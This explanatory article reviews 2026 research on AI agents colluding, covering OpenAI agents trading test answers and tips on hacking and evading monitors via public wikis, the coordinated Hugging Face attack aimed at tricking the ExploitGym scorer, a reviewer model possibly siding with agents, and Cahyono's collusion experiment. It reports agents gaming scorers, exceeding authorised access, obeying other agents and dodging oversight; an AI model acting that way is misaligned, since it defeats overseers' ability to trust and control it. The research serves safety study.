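In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective (a group of independent researchers) and several co-authors reported that agents had been communicating through public wikis. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the researchers documented about 18,000 messages posted under more than 3,700 names from 11 May to 22 June. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them trading answers to a timed test, and Fortune (2026) reports that they also shared tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. The messages probably came from internal tests of the agents' hacking abilities, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

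When a moderator on the main site began deleting pages, agents warned each other and made backup copies, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Volunteers later found more websites where agents had left messages.

Sharing a test answer takes an agent almost no effort, and it may get useful answers in return. Incentives and an open channel could therefore explain most of this without any loyalty between copies. Similar reasoning may have helped separate agents find the same place, which noze calls "a focal point, not a consciousness". But once a page was full of answers, any agent searching for them had a reason to stay. One agent can also use several names, so counting names may overstate the number of agents. To learn whether similarity mattered, OpenAI would have to give the same test to another company's model and see whether its agents joined in.

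### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine what had happened.

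Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack, hoping to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could trick the scorer. Many already had the data they needed and could have passed by submitting it, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

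The agents started with separate goals, since each had to pass its own task, but a general way to cheat would help all of them. Their tasks gave them a strong incentive to look for one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that an agent cannot solve 30% to 40% of the tasks in the intended way. The agents that met on the board were mostly those with the most reason to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed there came from 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

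Some details suggest that similar reasoning helped the agents coordinate. Agents often understood very terse messages from agents they had never encountered. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents with different weights also took part. But both models came from OpenAI and may have had much of their training in common.

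The channel let the agents do much more. Hundreds of them divided up the work, with coordinators handing out assignments. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent could not have reached even with much more time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise describes agents becoming more capable by using methods that others had shared.

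OpenAI suspects that its models developed the habit of contacting other agents because it trains them to work together on some tasks, and they generalised this to tasks they were supposed to do alone. During one training run for the research model, unauthorised communication became more common. This fits Meinke's argument that models may come to identify with other instances if they often work with them in training. If OpenAI is right, a different kind of training might have produced equally similar agents that ignored each other.

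The agents also adopted goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. If so, they might have obeyed anyone who posted there, including a person. Nobody tested this by keeping the tasks and the board the same but having the requests come from people or another developer's agents. Such a comparison could matter, because Claude tends to favour agents that carry its own name.

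### Agents that risked their own success

The strongest apparent evidence of loyalty between copies comes from what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", in which some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. One agent left behind a program that would send the others information about the scoring after the agent had finished. It reasoned that it would never see the result but that doing this would be altruistic.

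The sacrifice was often small, though. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents that had little of their budget left, and the recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One told an agent that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the hidden data in a way that the group thought would disqualify it. Hamilton's rule shows how little regard for others such an agent would need. Suppose it has a 2% chance of passing and gives this up to raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. The others gain 3 passes on average, so helping is worthwhile if

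r > 0.02 ÷ 3, or about 0.007.

Even an agent that valued another's success at a hundredth of its own would volunteer, so these cases don't show whether the agents cared about each other a great deal or hardly at all. When more was at stake, at least one agent was cautious. The agent that had first suggested reporting on the scorer considered a riskier version for itself, but worried that this might make it fail its task for little benefit. Other agents traded favours, each helping only if the other did the same.

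The group was also far from united. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and confused one another's identities, until some began signing their messages cryptographically. One announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. That figure excludes any that saw the board and soon left. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join, and describes others that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The Cooperative AI Foundation, by contrast, had seen no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group.

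Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They found that it often sided with the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They saw no specific lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. As when one instance audits another's accounts, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer is colluding or has the same blind spot.

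### Collusion with a different model

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, directly tested whether agents need a similar partner to collude. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept it only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs were always too long to send, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted joint acceptance as collusion.

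Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. Once a reward had led a pair to collude twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued it under different conditions. After learning that the reward had stopped, agents running on GPT-6-Luna still colluded in 56% of rounds, compared with 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time.

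Cahyono then replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent that had no memory of the collusion. The table shows how often the new pair colluded at least twice in the next five rounds while the reward continued.

| Agent that stayed | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 47% | 100% | 87% |

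If each pairing counts equally, collusion returned in 79% of cases when the newcomer ran on the same model as its partner and in 77% when it ran on a different one. Which model the newcomer ran on mattered more than whether it matched its partner's. DeepSeek agents colluded readily with any partner, while GPT-6-Luna agents were slower to do so. The partner's experience also made collusion more likely, since two new agents running on different models colluded in only 42% of cases.

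When the reward stopped, a newcomer that ran on the same model as its partner never accepted unverified work, though its partner often still did. Collusion in this experiment depended on the reward and on what the agents remembered, and hardly at all on whether they were alike. Cahyono did not test newcomers running on different models without the reward, or put a person in the newcomer's place. The experiment also used only one kind of task, and its rule was impossible to follow, which gave even honest agents a reason to ignore it.

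The colluding agents showed no sign of protecting each other. In a final test, Cahyono let them send complete logs and made one agent's work faulty. Its partner, which had accepted unverified work until then, read the logs and rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.
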